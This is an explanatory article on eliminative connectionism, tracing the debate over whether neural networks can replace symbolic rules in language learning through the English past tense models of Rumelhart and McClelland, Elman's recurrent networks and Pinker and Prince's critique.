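# Eliminative connectionism: can neural networks replace symbolic rules and innate structure in language learning?

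## Rules, variables and neural networks: the terms of the dispute

Connectionism is the practice of modelling the mind with networks of simple, neuron-like units that are adjusted gradually through experience. Eliminative connectionism is the position in cognitive science that such a network can fully explain how people learn and use language. In its supporters' theory, mental rules and symbols are only rough descriptions of what the network does. Its opponents Pinker and Prince coined the name in a long attack, *On Language and Connectionism* (1988).

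They were defending an old consensus. Students of language who disagreed about much else agreed that knowing a language means knowing rules and principles, and most cognitive scientists treated intelligence in general as the processing of symbolic expressions. Noam Chomsky's linguistics belongs to this tradition, and so does the philosopher Jerry Fodor's hypothesis that people think in an inner language with its own words and sentences. The connectionists challenged all of this, but much of their debate with their critics was about one small part of English grammar, the past tense.

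### The past tense as a test case

Most English verbs are regular, meaning that they form the past tense by adding -ed to the stem, the bare form of the verb. The ending sounds like "t" in "walked", like "d" in "jogged" and like a separate syllable in "sweated", depending on the last sound of the stem. Irregular verbs form the past tense in other ways. "Go" becomes "went", "sing" becomes "sang", and "hit" stays "hit". But irregular verbs still show some patterns. "Sing" and "ring" change alike, as do "feel" and "kneel", and the verbs that do not change at all end in "t" or "d".

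*On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1985) divides children's well-known progress through this system into three stages. At first a child uses only a few past forms, mostly irregular and mostly correct: "came", "got", "gave", "took" and "went", with perhaps "looked" and "needed". Then the child learns more verbs, most of them regular, and starts to make errors on words they used to get right, saying "comed" or "goed" and, somewhat later, "wented". Adding the regular ending to an irregular verb in this way is called overregularization. In the third stage the correct irregular forms return, but this takes years, and in the meantime a child may use the correct form and both kinds of wrong form in a single conversation.

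Adults do not say "goed", so children can hardly be copying it. A second piece of evidence comes from nonce words, which experimenters invent so that nobody can have heard them before. Jean Berko showed in 1958 that children who learn "rick" as the name of an action tend to say that someone "ricked". Berko argued that a child could have memorized "witches" but must be extending a pattern to say that the plural of "gulch" is "gulches", and took this as evidence that the child unconsciously knows a rule. The two camps disagree about whether extending a pattern is evidence of knowing a rule.

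### Symbols, variables and rules

The psychologist Gary Marcus defined the traditional terms in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998). In his account, a symbol is a mental code for a class whose members all get the same treatment in further processing. "Duck" is such a code. Once the mind classes Daffy as a duck, whatever it holds true of all ducks applies to Daffy without further learning. A variable is a placeholder that any member of a class can fill, like the x in "for all x, if x is a duck, then x can swim". An operation over variables is a step, such as copying or joining, that works in the same way whatever fills the placeholder. A rule is a mentally represented relation between variables.

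Under the rule "past tense = stem + -ed", a speaker who meets the verb "fax" for the first time classes it as a verb stem. The variable "stem" then takes "fax" as its value, and the joining operation attaches the ending to give "faxed". The ending's basic form does not depend on the word's sound, meaning or likeness to older verbs, so the rule would work equally well for a verb that resembled nothing else in English.

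Marcus compares this with the copy instruction in a computer chip, which copies the contents of one memory register to another. The instruction works correctly on a string of eight 1s even if the chip has never held a string ending in 1, because the designers defined copying for every string the register can hold.

A network unit that turns on whenever the word "cat" arrives, and at no other time, is a symbol in Marcus's sense because it treats all utterances of "cat" alike. Even the most radical connectionist models have symbols of this minimal kind, so the presence of symbols cannot decide the dispute. For Marcus, the real difference is whether a model has operations over variables.

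### How a network computes and learns

Each unit in a network carries a number, its activation. Units influence one another through connections, and each connection has a strength, or weight. In the scheme that Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, describes, the influence of one unit on another is the first unit's activation multiplied by the weight between them. The receiving unit adds up these influences and passes the total through a simple function, often a threshold:

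aⱼ = f(bⱼ + Σᵢ wᵢⱼ aᵢ)

Here aⱼ is the activation of the receiving unit, aᵢ the activation of each unit that feeds it, wᵢⱼ the weight between the two, and bⱼ the receiving unit's bias, a constant that makes the unit easier or harder to turn on. Suppose two units with activations 1 and 0.5 feed a third through weights of 0.8 and −0.4, with no bias. The total is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the third unit turns on if its threshold is 0.5. No unit in the network does a more complicated calculation than this.

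Units usually come in layers. The modeller sets the activations of the input layer to represent, say, a verb stem, and reads the answer from the output layer. Many networks have a hidden layer in between, whose units represent neither input nor output. Rumelhart and McClelland's past tense model had no hidden layer.

A network's input layer can represent words with localist or distributed coding, and the choice matters a good deal. In localist coding, each word has its own unit. In distributed coding, a word is a pattern over several units, each of which stands for some feature and is shared by many words. One past tense model that Marcus cites codes "bid" by turning on one unit for "b" at the start of the syllable, one for "i" in the middle and one for "d" at the end. "Bad" shares two of these units, so whatever the network learns about "bid" will partly carry over to "bad". With either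 coding, the response to a new word depends in part on how much it resembles the words in training, whereas the rule "stem + -ed" applies regardless of resemblance.

The network learns by correcting its errors. The weights usually start out random. The modeller presents a stem such as "walk", lets activation spread to the output, and compares the result with the pattern for "walked". The learning procedure then changes each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and the cycle repeats over many examples. If there is a hidden layer, the usual method is back-propagation, which works backwards from the output to calculate how much each connection contributed to the error. Each adjustment uses only information available at the connection itself, and no step compares words across the whole vocabulary to find what they have in common.

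After training, the network stores what it has learned in its weights. No unit or connection in Rumelhart and McClelland's model corresponds to a word, the regular rule or an exception. Pinker and Prince point out that this alone is weak evidence that the model contains no rules. Nobody could find rules by inspecting the circuit diagram of a digital computer either, even if the computer is running a program that proves theorems in logic.

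### Eliminating symbols or implementing them

The rest of the debate rests on the distinction between implementational and eliminative connectionism. In what Pinker and Prince call implementational connectionism, a network is the hardware on which a symbolic program runs. The network carries out elementary steps, such as matching an input against memory, and the way these steps fit together mirrors the rules. In eliminative connectionism, nothing in the network's parts, stages of learning or patterns of breakdown would correspond to the pieces of a symbolic theory, which would remain only as a convenient summary. A program and a description of the computer's chips are both exact at their own levels, but an eliminativist holds that rules are only approximate descriptions. Pinker and Prince also allowed for an intermediate view, in which studying networks would lead theorists to different symbols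 and operations without eliminating symbols altogether. Smolensky defended another intermediate view, limitivism, which holds that networks approach symbolic computation but never carry it out exactly.

Eliminativists rarely deny that people can follow rules on purpose, as when they use "i before e except after c" to spell a word. Their claim is about the fast, unreflective processing behind ordinary speech.

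For Marcus, the distinction means that eliminative connectionists must show both that their network matches human performance and that it is not a covert version of the symbolic theory they want to replace. The second is hard to show because the same program can run on silicon or Tinkertoys, so nobody can list every way a network might implement it and rule each one out. In practice, they can compare the network with a reasonable symbolic theory and look for differences in what the two predict or in the states they pass through on the way to an answer.

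Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), used the same distinction to pose a dilemma. They started from systematicity, the fact that anyone who can understand "Ann saw Bill" can also understand "Bill saw Ann". As Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) reconstruct the argument in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, networks either fail to reproduce this ability or reproduce it only by implementing a symbol system, in which case they add nothing to psychology proper. The philosopher David Chalmers objected in 1993 that if the basic features of networks ruled out systematicity, they would rule it out even for networks that implement symbol systems, which all sides accept are possible and which do have it. If Chalmers is right, to be effective, critics have to specify which networks they mean and say what those networks cannot learn.

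### Rules and beliefs

Philosophers use "eliminativism" for a more startling claim, and the two are easy to confuse. An eliminativist about something holds that it does not exist, as nearly everyone now holds about witches and about phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that if a certain kind of network turns out to be the right model of human memory, then beliefs do not exist either.

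Ramsey and colleagues start from how people ordinarily explain one another. Alice wanted to send some e-mail from her office, and she also wanted to see her research assistant there. We ordinarily accept that only one of these desires may have caused her to go, even though she had both. On this view, beliefs and desires are separate items with contents, and each may or may not affect what a person does on a given occasion. Ramsey and colleagues then trained a small network, with sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit, to judge sixteen sentences such as "Dogs have fur" true or false. It learned to do so, and it also accepted "Cats have legs", which was not in the training set. But no single part of the network stored the fact that dogs have fur. When they trained a second network on the same sentences plus one more, its weights differed throughout from the first network's,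 and no identifiable part of it represented the extra belief. In a network like this, there is no fact about which belief caused a given output.

Critics replied that such toy networks are poor models of memory. They may well be, but Ramsey and colleagues claimed only that if the networks are correct, people do not have beliefs. They offered no argument that the networks are correct. They expected Fodor and Pylyshyn to welcome the reasoning and conclude that, since people plainly have beliefs, the networks must be wrong. The argument applies only to networks that their makers offer as psychological theories in their own right, so it does not affect implementational connectionism.

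Linguists and psychologists introduced rules of grammar to explain data, whereas beliefs are part of how people ordinarily understand each other. Someone can deny that children use rules to inflect verbs and still accept that children believe dogs have fur. As a theory of language, eliminative connectionism needs to deny only that people use rules of grammar.

### Three questions that are easily confused

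Much of the literature is hard to follow unless one distinguishes three questions: whether behaviour fits a rule, whether the mind represents a rule, and whether that rule is innate.

A pattern can fit a rule even if nothing represents that rule. Rumelhart and McClelland borrow an example from the psychologist Elizabeth Bates. The cells of a honeycomb form a regular geometric pattern because of the forces that balls of wax exert on one another under pressure, and no statement of that pattern exists anywhere in the hive. Daniel Dennett gives a similar example, in which the designer of a chess program complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The rival reliably did so, though no line of its code contained that instruction. Rescorla (2019), in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, answers on behalf of the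 symbolic tradition that a symbol system need not explicitly represent every rule it obeys. A chess program represents the positions on the board, but some of the rules for handling those representations may be built into the way it runs.

This reply matters for the past tense because Rumelhart and McClelland argued against what they called the "explicit, inaccessible rule" view, which holds that the mind stores rules as propositions in a code that only the language system can access. A mechanism that added -ed to any stem without consulting a stored proposition would escape that criticism, but it would still perform an operation over variables. Evidence against stored propositions is therefore not necessarily evidence against symbol manipulation.

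Behaviour also does not easily reveal the mechanism that produces it. The philosopher Gareth Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred possible sentences. One speaker might know the twenty words and how to combine them, while another might have learned each sentence separately. Nobody could tell the two apart from their use of those hundred sentences. Evans proposed teaching both speakers a new name in one sentence and seeing who understood it with the other nine predicates. Berko's nonce words apply the same test to verbs. Inflecting a new verb shows that a speaker has gone beyond a memorized list, but it does not show that the speaker is using a rule, because a network that generalizes by resemblance can also inflect many new verbs. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that people may behave as a symbolic system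 would because network-like mechanisms approximate that system extremely well.

Innateness is a separate question. Nobody thinks that "stem + -ed" is inborn, since a child who grows up with Mandarin never acquires it. Nativists have proposed an inborn device for finding rules, which tries out hypotheses, drops those that fail, and considers only the kinds of rules that human languages allow. On that account, the English rule is both represented and learned. Symbols might be learned too. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) report symbol-like structure in trained networks whose designers had not built it in. They add that language models are trained on vastly more words than any child hears, and that a learner with a child's experience may need a head start. Conversely, a child could be born with a great deal of structure,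 such as a particular arrangement of connections, without being born with any rules.

### Chronology, 1986 to 2026

- 1986: Rumelhart and McClelland publish their past tense model, which had circulated as a report since October 1985, in the collection *Parallel Distributed Processing*.
- 1988: Pinker and Prince attack the model in detail, Fodor and Pylyshyn attack connectionism on general grounds, and Smolensky sets out the limitivist alternative.
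- 1990: Jeffrey Elman introduces the simple recurrent network, which predicts the next word in a sentence and feeds its own previous internal state back in. Smolensky publishes tensor product representations, a way to store a symbolic structure in a list of numbers. Ramsey, Stich and Garon extend the debate to beliefs.
- 1998: Marcus argues that the networks then in favour cannot learn to extend a relation to arbitrary new items.
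- 2012: After years in which the debate had drifted to the edge of cognitive science, the success of deep networks, with many layers and far more training data, begins to revive it.
- 2017: Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduce the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT and other large language models.
- 2024: Russin and colleagues review the newer networks and conclude that they have plausibly overcome the first half of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma, the charge that networks cannot match human behaviour.
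- 2025: *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* defends symbolic theories as accounts of the problems that minds solve, while doubting that they describe the mechanism.
- 2026: McCoy and colleagues replace the internal representations of several language models with explicitly symbolic approximations, find that the models' behaviour changes little, and argue for limitivism.

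## The case for replacing rules with networks

Rumelhart and McClelland, who built the first past tense networks, stated a more cautious aim than the label "eliminative" suggests. They accepted that rules closely describe what speakers do, and argued only that the mind need not store them. They expected critics to reply either that networks lack the computational power for operations that explicit rules handle easily, or that only rules can explain certain details of language learning. They answered the second objection by building a model of the past tense.

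### How the 1986 model forms a past tense

The model takes the sounds of a verb stem as input and produces the sounds of a past tense form. It has no information about what the verb means or whether it is regular.

Since words differ in length, the modellers needed a way to code any word on a fixed set of units. They borrowed a scheme from the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren, which stores each sound together with its two neighbours. "Came" becomes three overlapping triples, with # marking the edge of the word:

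#-k-a, k-a-m, a-m-#

No unit encodes the order of the triples, but their overlaps usually determine it. "Slit" and "silt", for example, contain the same sounds but have no triple in common. The triples also preserve the last sound of the stem, which the regular ending depends on.

With 35 different sounds there are 42,875 possible triples, and a network with a unit for each would need about two billion connections. Such units would also be so specific that learning about one verb would not help with another. So Rumelhart and McClelland used units that stand for triples of features instead. One unit, for example, turns on for a stop or nasal consonant followed by a vowel and then another stop or nasal, as in "came", "bid" and "map". Each sound triple turns on 16 such units, and 460 units were enough to code the common verbs of English. They then blurred the code by also turning on most of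 the units that closely resembled those 16, so that learning about one verb helped with more of the others.

The part of the model that learns is a single layer of weights from 460 input units to 460 output units, 211,600 weights in all, which start at zero. Each output unit adds up its weighted input and turns on with a probability of

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(net − θ)/T))

Here net is the total input, θ is the unit's threshold, and T sets how random the result is. If net equals θ, the unit turns on half the time. Because of this randomness, the same network can give different answers on different occasions, much as a child may say both "went" and "goed".

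Training corrects each output unit separately. If a unit is off when it should be on, the weights to it from all active input units go up by one and its threshold goes down by one. If it is on when it should be off, those weights go down by one and its threshold goes up by one. If the unit is correct, its weights and threshold stay the same. A separate, fixed network turns the finished pattern of features back into a string of sounds.

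McClelland and Patterson, in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, explain what this procedure does with a verb such as "help". The stem turns on units for a final unvoiced sound (one made without vibrating the vocal cords), and the correct answer turns on units for an added "t". Many other verbs pair these features, so the weights between the two groups of units grow. Most verbs also keep most of their sounds, so each unit for the earlier part of the word gains a strong connection to its counterpart in the output. The trained network therefore reproduces the stem and adds the right ending, but it has learned to do so separately for each unit.

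### From "broke" to "breaked" and back

Children's accuracy on irregular verbs falls and then recovers, a pattern known as the U-shaped curve. Rumelhart and McClelland first reproduced it in a toy network small enough to inspect by hand, with eight input and eight output units. Each input turns on one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The correct output repeats the first two and switches the last, so 2-4-7 becomes 2-4-8. The first two units stand for a stem and the last for an inflection. Rumelhart and McClelland made one of the 18 possible patterns irregular, so 1-4-7 stays 1-4-7.

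Training began with two patterns, the exception and one regular example. After 20 presentations of each, the output units were right nearly 90 percent of the time. The network had stored two separate associations and had nothing to generalize from. Training then continued with all 18 patterns. Nine of these turn on input unit 7, and for eight of them the correct output includes unit 8. On each pass, eight examples push the weights from unit 7 towards the regular answer and one pushes them the other way. After ten passes, the network was regularizing the exception it had earlier got right.

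The same procedure also produces the recovery. Correct answers change no weights, so the regular patterns have less effect as the network learns them, and most remaining errors come from the exception. Correcting these errors gradually builds strong positive connections from units 1 and 4 to output unit 7, and strong negative ones to output unit 8. Smaller adjustments keep similar patterns such as 1-5-7 regular. After 40 passes the network still got the exception wrong more than half the time, but after 500 it was nearly always right.

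The full model follows the same course. Rumelhart and McClelland trained it for ten passes on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. They then added 410 verbs of medium frequency, 334 of them regular, and ran another 190 passes through all 420. The addition cut the share of irregular verbs from 80 percent to 20 percent in a single step.

To see what errors the model was making, the modellers compared four candidates for each irregular verb. For "give" these were "gave", "give", "gived" and "gaved", and each candidate's strength depended on how much of the output it accounted for. During the first ten passes, the correct forms became much stronger than the others. From about the eleventh pass to the thirtieth, the two regularized forms together were stronger than the correct one. After that the correct forms were stronger again, and by the end the model made almost no errors on the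 420 verbs. The modellers supplied the candidates because they estimated that letting the model compose its own answers throughout training would have taken over three years of computer time.

The dip starts exactly when the new verbs are added, and critics soon objected that no child's experience changes so abruptly. Rumelhart and McClelland admitted that their schedule exaggerated the change. They defended it by arguing that children can learn the past tense only of verbs whose present tense they have already mastered, and that children's vocabularies grow explosively at some point.

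The finer pattern of errors is harder to attribute to the training schedule. Joan Bybee and Dan Slobin had found that preschoolers tend to add -ed to verbs that do not end in "t" or "d" and to leave those that do unchanged. The model developed the same tendency. They had also found that children regularize verbs like "blow" and "fly" most often and verbs like "feel" and "catch" least often, and the model's ranking was similar, especially early in the dip. Bybee and Slobin suggested that children fail to connect "flew" with "fly" because the two sound so different. This cannot explain the model's errors, because the model always receives both forms together. Rumelhart and McClelland's explanation is that "felt" and "caught" end in "t", as many regular forms do, whereas "flew", "saw" and "drew" each depart from the general pattern in a different way.

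### Eighty-six unseen verbs

Rumelhart and McClelland then froze the weights and tested the model on 86 less common verbs, 72 regular and 14 irregular, that were not in its training data. They report that it produced 92 percent of the features correctly for the regular verbs and almost 85 percent for the irregular ones, compared with the 50 percent that guessing would give.

A form can have most of its features right and still be the wrong word, so they also had the model generate whole words. They counted any form whose strength reached 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. By this measure, the model produced the correct past tense for 60 of the 72 regular verbs, though for 12 of these a wrong form also passed the threshold. For six verbs, including "jump" and "warm", no form reached it. The model never added the wrong version of the regular ending, such as "d" where English requires "t".

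The model mostly regularized the irregular verbs, as a child would, as in "catched" and "digged". But it also produced "wept", "clung" and the unchanged "bid", none of which it had been taught. It had picked up these smaller patterns from verbs such as "sleep" and "swing". The same patterns led it to give "sept" as the past tense of "sip".

The model also made stranger errors. It gave seven verbs a double ending, as in "typted" and "stepted". It turned "mail" into "membled" and "tour" into "toureder", which Rumelhart and McClelland agreed people would be unlikely to say. They suggested that extra connections among the output units might filter out such forms, but they had not tried this. In the model's defence, they noted that the young children in Berko's study gave the regular past tense of made-up verbs only 51 percent of the time. The comparison shows that children also apply the rule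 imperfectly, but not that they fail in the same way as the model.

Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that, at least for the past tense, a child has "no induction problem". The rule theory requires the child to work out the rule and which verbs are exceptions to it. Their model uses one procedure for all verbs, regular or irregular, familiar or new, without sorting them into these classes.

### Predicting the next word

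Inflecting single words is a small part of knowing a language. Sentences arrive one word at a time, so a network that processes them needs some way to represent order. Modellers had often given each position in a sequence its own input units. A network built this way has to learn a pattern afresh in each position, because 011100000 and the same pattern shifted two places, 000111000, share only one active unit.

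Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, gave the network a memory. After each word, his simple recurrent network copies the activations of its hidden units to a set of context units, which feed back into the hidden layer along with the next word. Each hidden state therefore depends on the current word and the previous hidden state, and through that state on earlier words. The network is trained to predict the next word, which requires no teacher because the next word in the input is the correct answer.

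Elman trained the network on 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", with no breaks between them. Each of the 29 words had its own input unit, so the encoding made "cat" no more similar to "dog" than to "break". Even an ideal learner could not predict every word, but it could match how often each word follows a given beginning. After six passes through the sentences, the network's predictions came close to those frequencies.

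Elman then recorded the hidden units' response to each word, averaged it over all the contexts in which the word occurred, and grouped the words by similarity. Nouns fell into one group and verbs into another. The verbs divided according to whether they take an object, and the nouns into animate and inanimate. The animate nouns split into humans and animals, and the inanimate nouns included clusters for food and for breakable things. A colleague warned Elman that averaging can create such clusters artificially, but they remained when he analysed all the individual occurrences without averaging.

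He also replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", throughout the test sentences and allowed no further learning. "Zog" took the place of "man" in the grouping, among the words for humans, purely because of the contexts in which it appeared. The network still had no concept of a human. McClelland compared its task to learning a language by listening to the radio.

These word classes differ from the categories in a symbolic grammar, where every noun carries the same label. In Elman's network, no two occurrences of "boy" produced exactly the same hidden state, because each state also reflected the preceding words. The states for "boy" still lay close together, within a larger region occupied by nouns. Elman saw this as an advantage because a single state could represent both the kind of word and a particular use of it.

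Short sentences like these are a weak test of grammar. Linguists' standard argument for abstract structure uses sentences such as "boys who Mary chases feed cats", where the verb "feed" must agree with "boys" even though "Mary" is closer to it. Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, generated sentences of this type from a small artificial grammar with about two dozen words. The network could not learn the task when trained on the full range of sentences from the start, but it succeeded when Elman started with simple sentences and added complex ones in stages.

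The trained network predicted a plural verb after "boys who Mary chases". "Chases" normally needs an object after it, but the network did not predict a noun there, because "boys" already serves as the object. Even after "boys who Mary", it favoured verbs that take an object. Its predictions on newly generated sentences were close to the true probabilities.

To find out how the network kept track of "boys", Elman looked for the directions in which its 70 hidden units varied most. One of these directions reflected whether the main subject was singular or plural. He compared "boy who boys chase chases boy" with "boys who boys chase chase boy", neither of which had occurred in training. The hidden states for the two sentences differed along this direction throughout the relative clause and came together once the main verb arrived and the information was no longer needed.

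A quantity that has one value for singular and another for plural, and is held until the verb arrives, is arguably a lot like a variable, but Elman stressed its differences from a symbolic parser's memory. The network's record of a sentence became unreliable after about three levels of embedding, with no fixed cut-off. People have similar trouble with sentences like "the cat the dog the mouse saw chased ran away", and they do better when the meaning helps. Elman compared words to the numbers of a combination lock. Each number moves the lock into a new state, and the final state depends on the whole sequence, but the lock does not store the numbers as parts of a structure.

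### One mechanism for "walked" and "kept"

Rumelhart and McClelland had shown that one mechanism could produce both regular and irregular forms. Later connectionists argued that patterns in the language are a reason to prefer a single mechanism. Pinker's words-and-rules theory has two, an associative memory for irregular forms and a rule for regular ones. McClelland and Patterson object that most irregular verbs are partly regular. "Keep" becomes "kept", for example, which has an unusual vowel but retains the stem's consonants and adds a "t" sound, as a regular verb ending in "p" would.

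They found that 59 percent of 181 English irregular verbs from a list by Pinker and Prince have past tenses ending in "t" or "d". These include "had", "said", "told", "built" and "brought", as well as "hit", whose stem already ends in "t". Nearly all the rest, such as "sang" and "rose", keep the consonants of the stem and change only the vowel. Only "be", "go", and the compounds "forgo" and "undergo" have nothing in common with the regular pattern.

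A single network can easily produce this partial regularity, which connectionists call quasi-regularity. The weights that turn "help" into "helped" also produce most of "kept" from "keep", and what the network has learned from "sleep", "creep" and "weep" changes the vowel. In a theory with two separate mechanisms, the rule plays no part in producing "kept". Pinker's associative memory can explain why "kept" resembles "slept", but McClelland and Patterson argue that it doesn't explain why so many irregular forms resemble regular ones. Seidenberg and Plaut (2014), in *Quasiregularity and Its Discontents*, make the same point with "made", which is irregular but sounds just as the regular past tense of a verb "to may" would.

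A defender of rules could answer that the resemblance is left over from the history of English and need not reflect how speakers produce the words today. Seidenberg and Plaut acknowledge this possibility. Partial regularity therefore makes a single mechanism a more economical explanation, but it can't establish that speakers have only one.

Graded generalization provides more direct evidence. A rule for all verb stems should treat every made-up verb alike, yet when Berko asked adults for the past tense of "gling", 75 percent of the responses were "glang" or "glung". The words-and-rules theory can explain this as interference from memory, since "gling" resembles "sing" and "ring". Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes later found that resemblance to existing verbs affects regular forms too, which is harder for the theory to explain. People rated the regular past tense of a made-up verb more highly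 when the verb had the same kind of ending as a consistently regular group, such as the more than 300 English verbs that end in sounds like those of "rush" and "laugh". This preference remained after Albright and Hayes allowed for competition from irregular patterns.

Seidenberg and Plaut think most of the experimental evidence shows that regular and irregular verbs differ by degree and that the same factors affect both. In their view, the rule "stem + -ed" is a useful summary of the largest pattern among many smaller ones. They compare it to the first principal component in statistics, the single dimension that captures the most variation in the data. The rule is much easier to communicate than thousands of network weights, but it is not what causes people to say "walked".

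Replacing rules with networks changes what a theory of language has to explain. Chomsky held that linguists should first describe what speakers know, and that the study of how people learn and use that knowledge depends on this description. In a network, the knowledge consists of the weights that do the processing, so connectionists saw no reason to study knowledge and processing separately. They also saw no need for machinery specific to language. Seidenberg and Plaut mention a later network that both pronounced written words and formed past tenses. But they do not regard such models as blank slates, since a network cannot learn the learning procedure it starts with.

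### What would count against the view

McClelland and Patterson say three findings would contradict their theory. The first would be that children acquire the regular past tense suddenly, whereas a network that learns through small changes to its weights should improve gradually. The second would be that the regular ending applies uniformly, whatever a verb's sound or meaning. The third would be that a genetic defect or brain injury can disable regular inflection while sparing irregular verbs, beyond what a general difficulty with speech sounds would explain. They believe the evidence supports their theory on all three points, but Pinker interprets much of the same evidence the opposite way.

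McClelland and Patterson also say that a network can closely approximate a strict rule if the pattern it learns has no exceptions, as with the English ending -ing. In such cases, perfectly uniform behaviour would not be evidence against networks. They concede that a theory whose rules gain strength gradually, compete with one another and respond to sound and meaning could become impossible to distinguish from theirs by experiment. Graded results therefore count against the all-or-nothing rule that Pinker proposed, but are compatible with other kinds of rule.

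A more demanding test uses verbs that are less like known ones, because Rumelhart and McClelland wrote that their model could not generalize at all if verb stems had nothing in common. People, however, readily give "ploamphed" as the past tense of "ploamph", a made-up verb with no close neighbours in English. A defender can say that "ploamph" is not wholly new, since it shares its final sound with "laugh". The theory would face more difficulty if people kept adding the regular ending with equal confidence as new verbs became less like known ones, while networks did not.

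Rumelhart and McClelland also made predictions specific enough to be proved wrong. They expected native speakers to produce occasional double endings like "dripted", mostly on verbs ending in "p" or "k". They also expected children to leave short verbs ending in "t" or "d" unchanged more often than longer ones. If these predictions failed, that would count against the 1986 model but not against the general view that networks can replace rules, which other networks could still support.

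The general view is more vulnerable to the other objection they anticipated, that networks lack the power to do what rules do, which they dismissed as mistaken. Elman's results partly support them, since his network handled new sentences and kept agreement across intervening clauses. But the new sentences used familiar words in familiar constructions. Elman noted that he had tested generalization only in a limited way, and that it remained to be seen whether the network could extend what it had learned to noun phrases with a different structure.

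## Pinker and Prince: what the past tense model got wrong, and a theory with both memory and rules

Pinker and Prince called the 1986 model a tour de force and admired its exact predictions, but most of their paper is about its faults as a theory of what children learn. Some faults come from the way Rumelhart and McClelland coded words, so a different network could avoid them. Others come from representing a word only as a set of sound features, which many networks do.

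### Faults of the sound triples

The model stores a word as an unordered set of overlapping triples, and this code cannot keep all words apart. The Australian language Oykangand has the words "albal", meaning "straight", and "albalbal", meaning "ramrod straight". Both contain the same five triples:

#-a-l, a-l-b, l-b-a, b-a-l, a-l-#

Nothing in the set shows whether the middle three occur once or twice.

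The code also hides similarities. It represents "slit" and "silt" as entirely different words, yet English speakers have swapped neighbouring sounds like these several times: "bird" was once "brid", and "horse" was "hross". Using features instead of whole sounds helps only a little, since turning "brid" into "bird" still changes as much of the code as turning it into "bald". Even the regular ending is awkward to represent. To turn "kill" into "killed", the model has to replace the triple i-l-# with two new ones, i-l-d and l-d-#, instead of just adding a "d".

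These faults are specific to one way of encoding words. Pinker and Prince argued that any network that breaks words into unordered features needs something like the triples, but a network can instead use separate units for each position in the word.

The model can also learn patterns that no language uses, such as forming words by reversing them, so that "pit" becomes "tip" and "brag" becomes "garb". To copy a word, the model must connect the input unit for each triple A-B-C to the matching output unit, and to reverse it, the model must connect that input unit to the output unit for C-B-A. All weights start at zero, so reversing is as easy to learn as copying. Pinker and Prince held that a theory of language learning should explain why such patterns never occur, and they presumed that people cannot represent them mentally. Their argument depends on that presumption, because languages might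 lack reversal for another reason, perhaps because listeners would have trouble recognizing the stem. The model learns reversal easily because it represents words as triples, but Pinker and Prince's broader complaint, that densely connected networks learn almost any correlation in their input, applies to many other networks too.

Another objection is that the three sounds of the regular past tense ending also occur in adjectives such as "hooked", "long-nosed" and "one-handed". The -s ending varies similarly in "hawks", "dogs" and "hoses", and in verbs and possessives. Pinker and Prince explained all of this with two general sound rules. Neighbouring consonants at the end of a word agree in voicing, and a vowel separates two consonants that are too alike. A network that handles only the past tense has to learn the pattern, and about ten other networks would have to learn it again. This counts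 against having one network for each inflection, but a network that handled several inflections together could learn the pattern once.

### Different words with the same sound

The model receives only the sounds of a verb's stem, so it cannot produce different past tenses for verbs that sound the same, such as "ring" ("rang") and "wring" ("wrung"). "Lie" poses the same problem, since its past tense is "lied" when it means telling untruths and "lay" when it means reclining.

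Adding units for meaning would let the network tell "ring" from "wring", but Pinker and Prince objected that it would also lead the network to give similar past tenses to verbs with similar meanings. English does not follow that pattern. "Hit", "strike" and "slap" are close in meaning, but their past tenses are "hit", "struck" and "slapped". "Stand" and "understand" differ in meaning but change in the same way. For Pinker and Prince, all that matters is that "ring" and "wring" are different words, and a set of features does not record that fact. No network that receives only sounds can tell the two verbs apart. Experiments would have to show whether a network with units for meaning also generalizes wrongly from meaning.

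Verbs made from nouns cause a similar problem. In baseball, a batter whose high ball is caught has "flied out", not "flown out". An army "ringed the city with artillery", and a hockey player "high-sticked the goalie". Pinker and Prince explained that only verb roots can have irregular past tenses. The baseball verb comes from the noun "fly", as in "fly ball", and nouns have no past tense, so the verb takes the regular ending. "Overthrow" and "withstand" come directly from verbs and keep their irregular forms. A change of meaning alone does not make a verb regular, since "come", "go" and "set" keep the same past tense in dozens of figurative uses.

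Speakers follow this principle without being taught it. The journalist H. L. Mencken noted that Americans began to say "broadcasted" and "joy-rided" in the 1920s, though purists tried and failed to stop them. Any network without information about a word's origin will get such verbs wrong. Its designers could supply that information as an input, but they would then be giving the network part of the grammar it was supposed to make unnecessary.

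### No unit for "any stem"

Pinker and Prince estimated that hundreds of languages, and probably thousands, form words by copying the whole stem, roughly as in "dum-dum". The model could memorize particular copied words, but it could not learn the instruction "copy the stem", because nothing in it stands for a stem regardless of its sounds. They thought the English past tense also requires a way to represent the stem regardless of its sounds. The model connects the ending to the features of verbs it was trained on, so a new verb with too few of those features may get no ending.

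Pinker and Prince found support for this in the model's test on 72 new regular verbs. Unlike Rumelhart and McClelland, they also counted a verb as a failure if a wrong form passed the threshold alongside the right one, which brought the failures to 24, a third of the total. The model gave no answer for six verbs, such as "jump" and "soak". These do not resemble irregular verbs, so competition from irregular patterns is an unlikely cause. Its wrong answers included "squakt" for "squat", "brawned" for "brown" and "shipt" for "shape". Pinker and Prince judged its response to 20 of the 72 verbs, or 28 percent, to be seriously wrong.

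Rumelhart and McClelland had defended the model by pointing out that young children also do poorly on new verbs. Pinker and Prince answered that the experiments showing this underestimate children, and that in any case children grow into adults who have no trouble forming the past tense of "soak" or "glare". This is a fair reply, although the model had learned only a few hundred regular verbs and an adult knows thousands.

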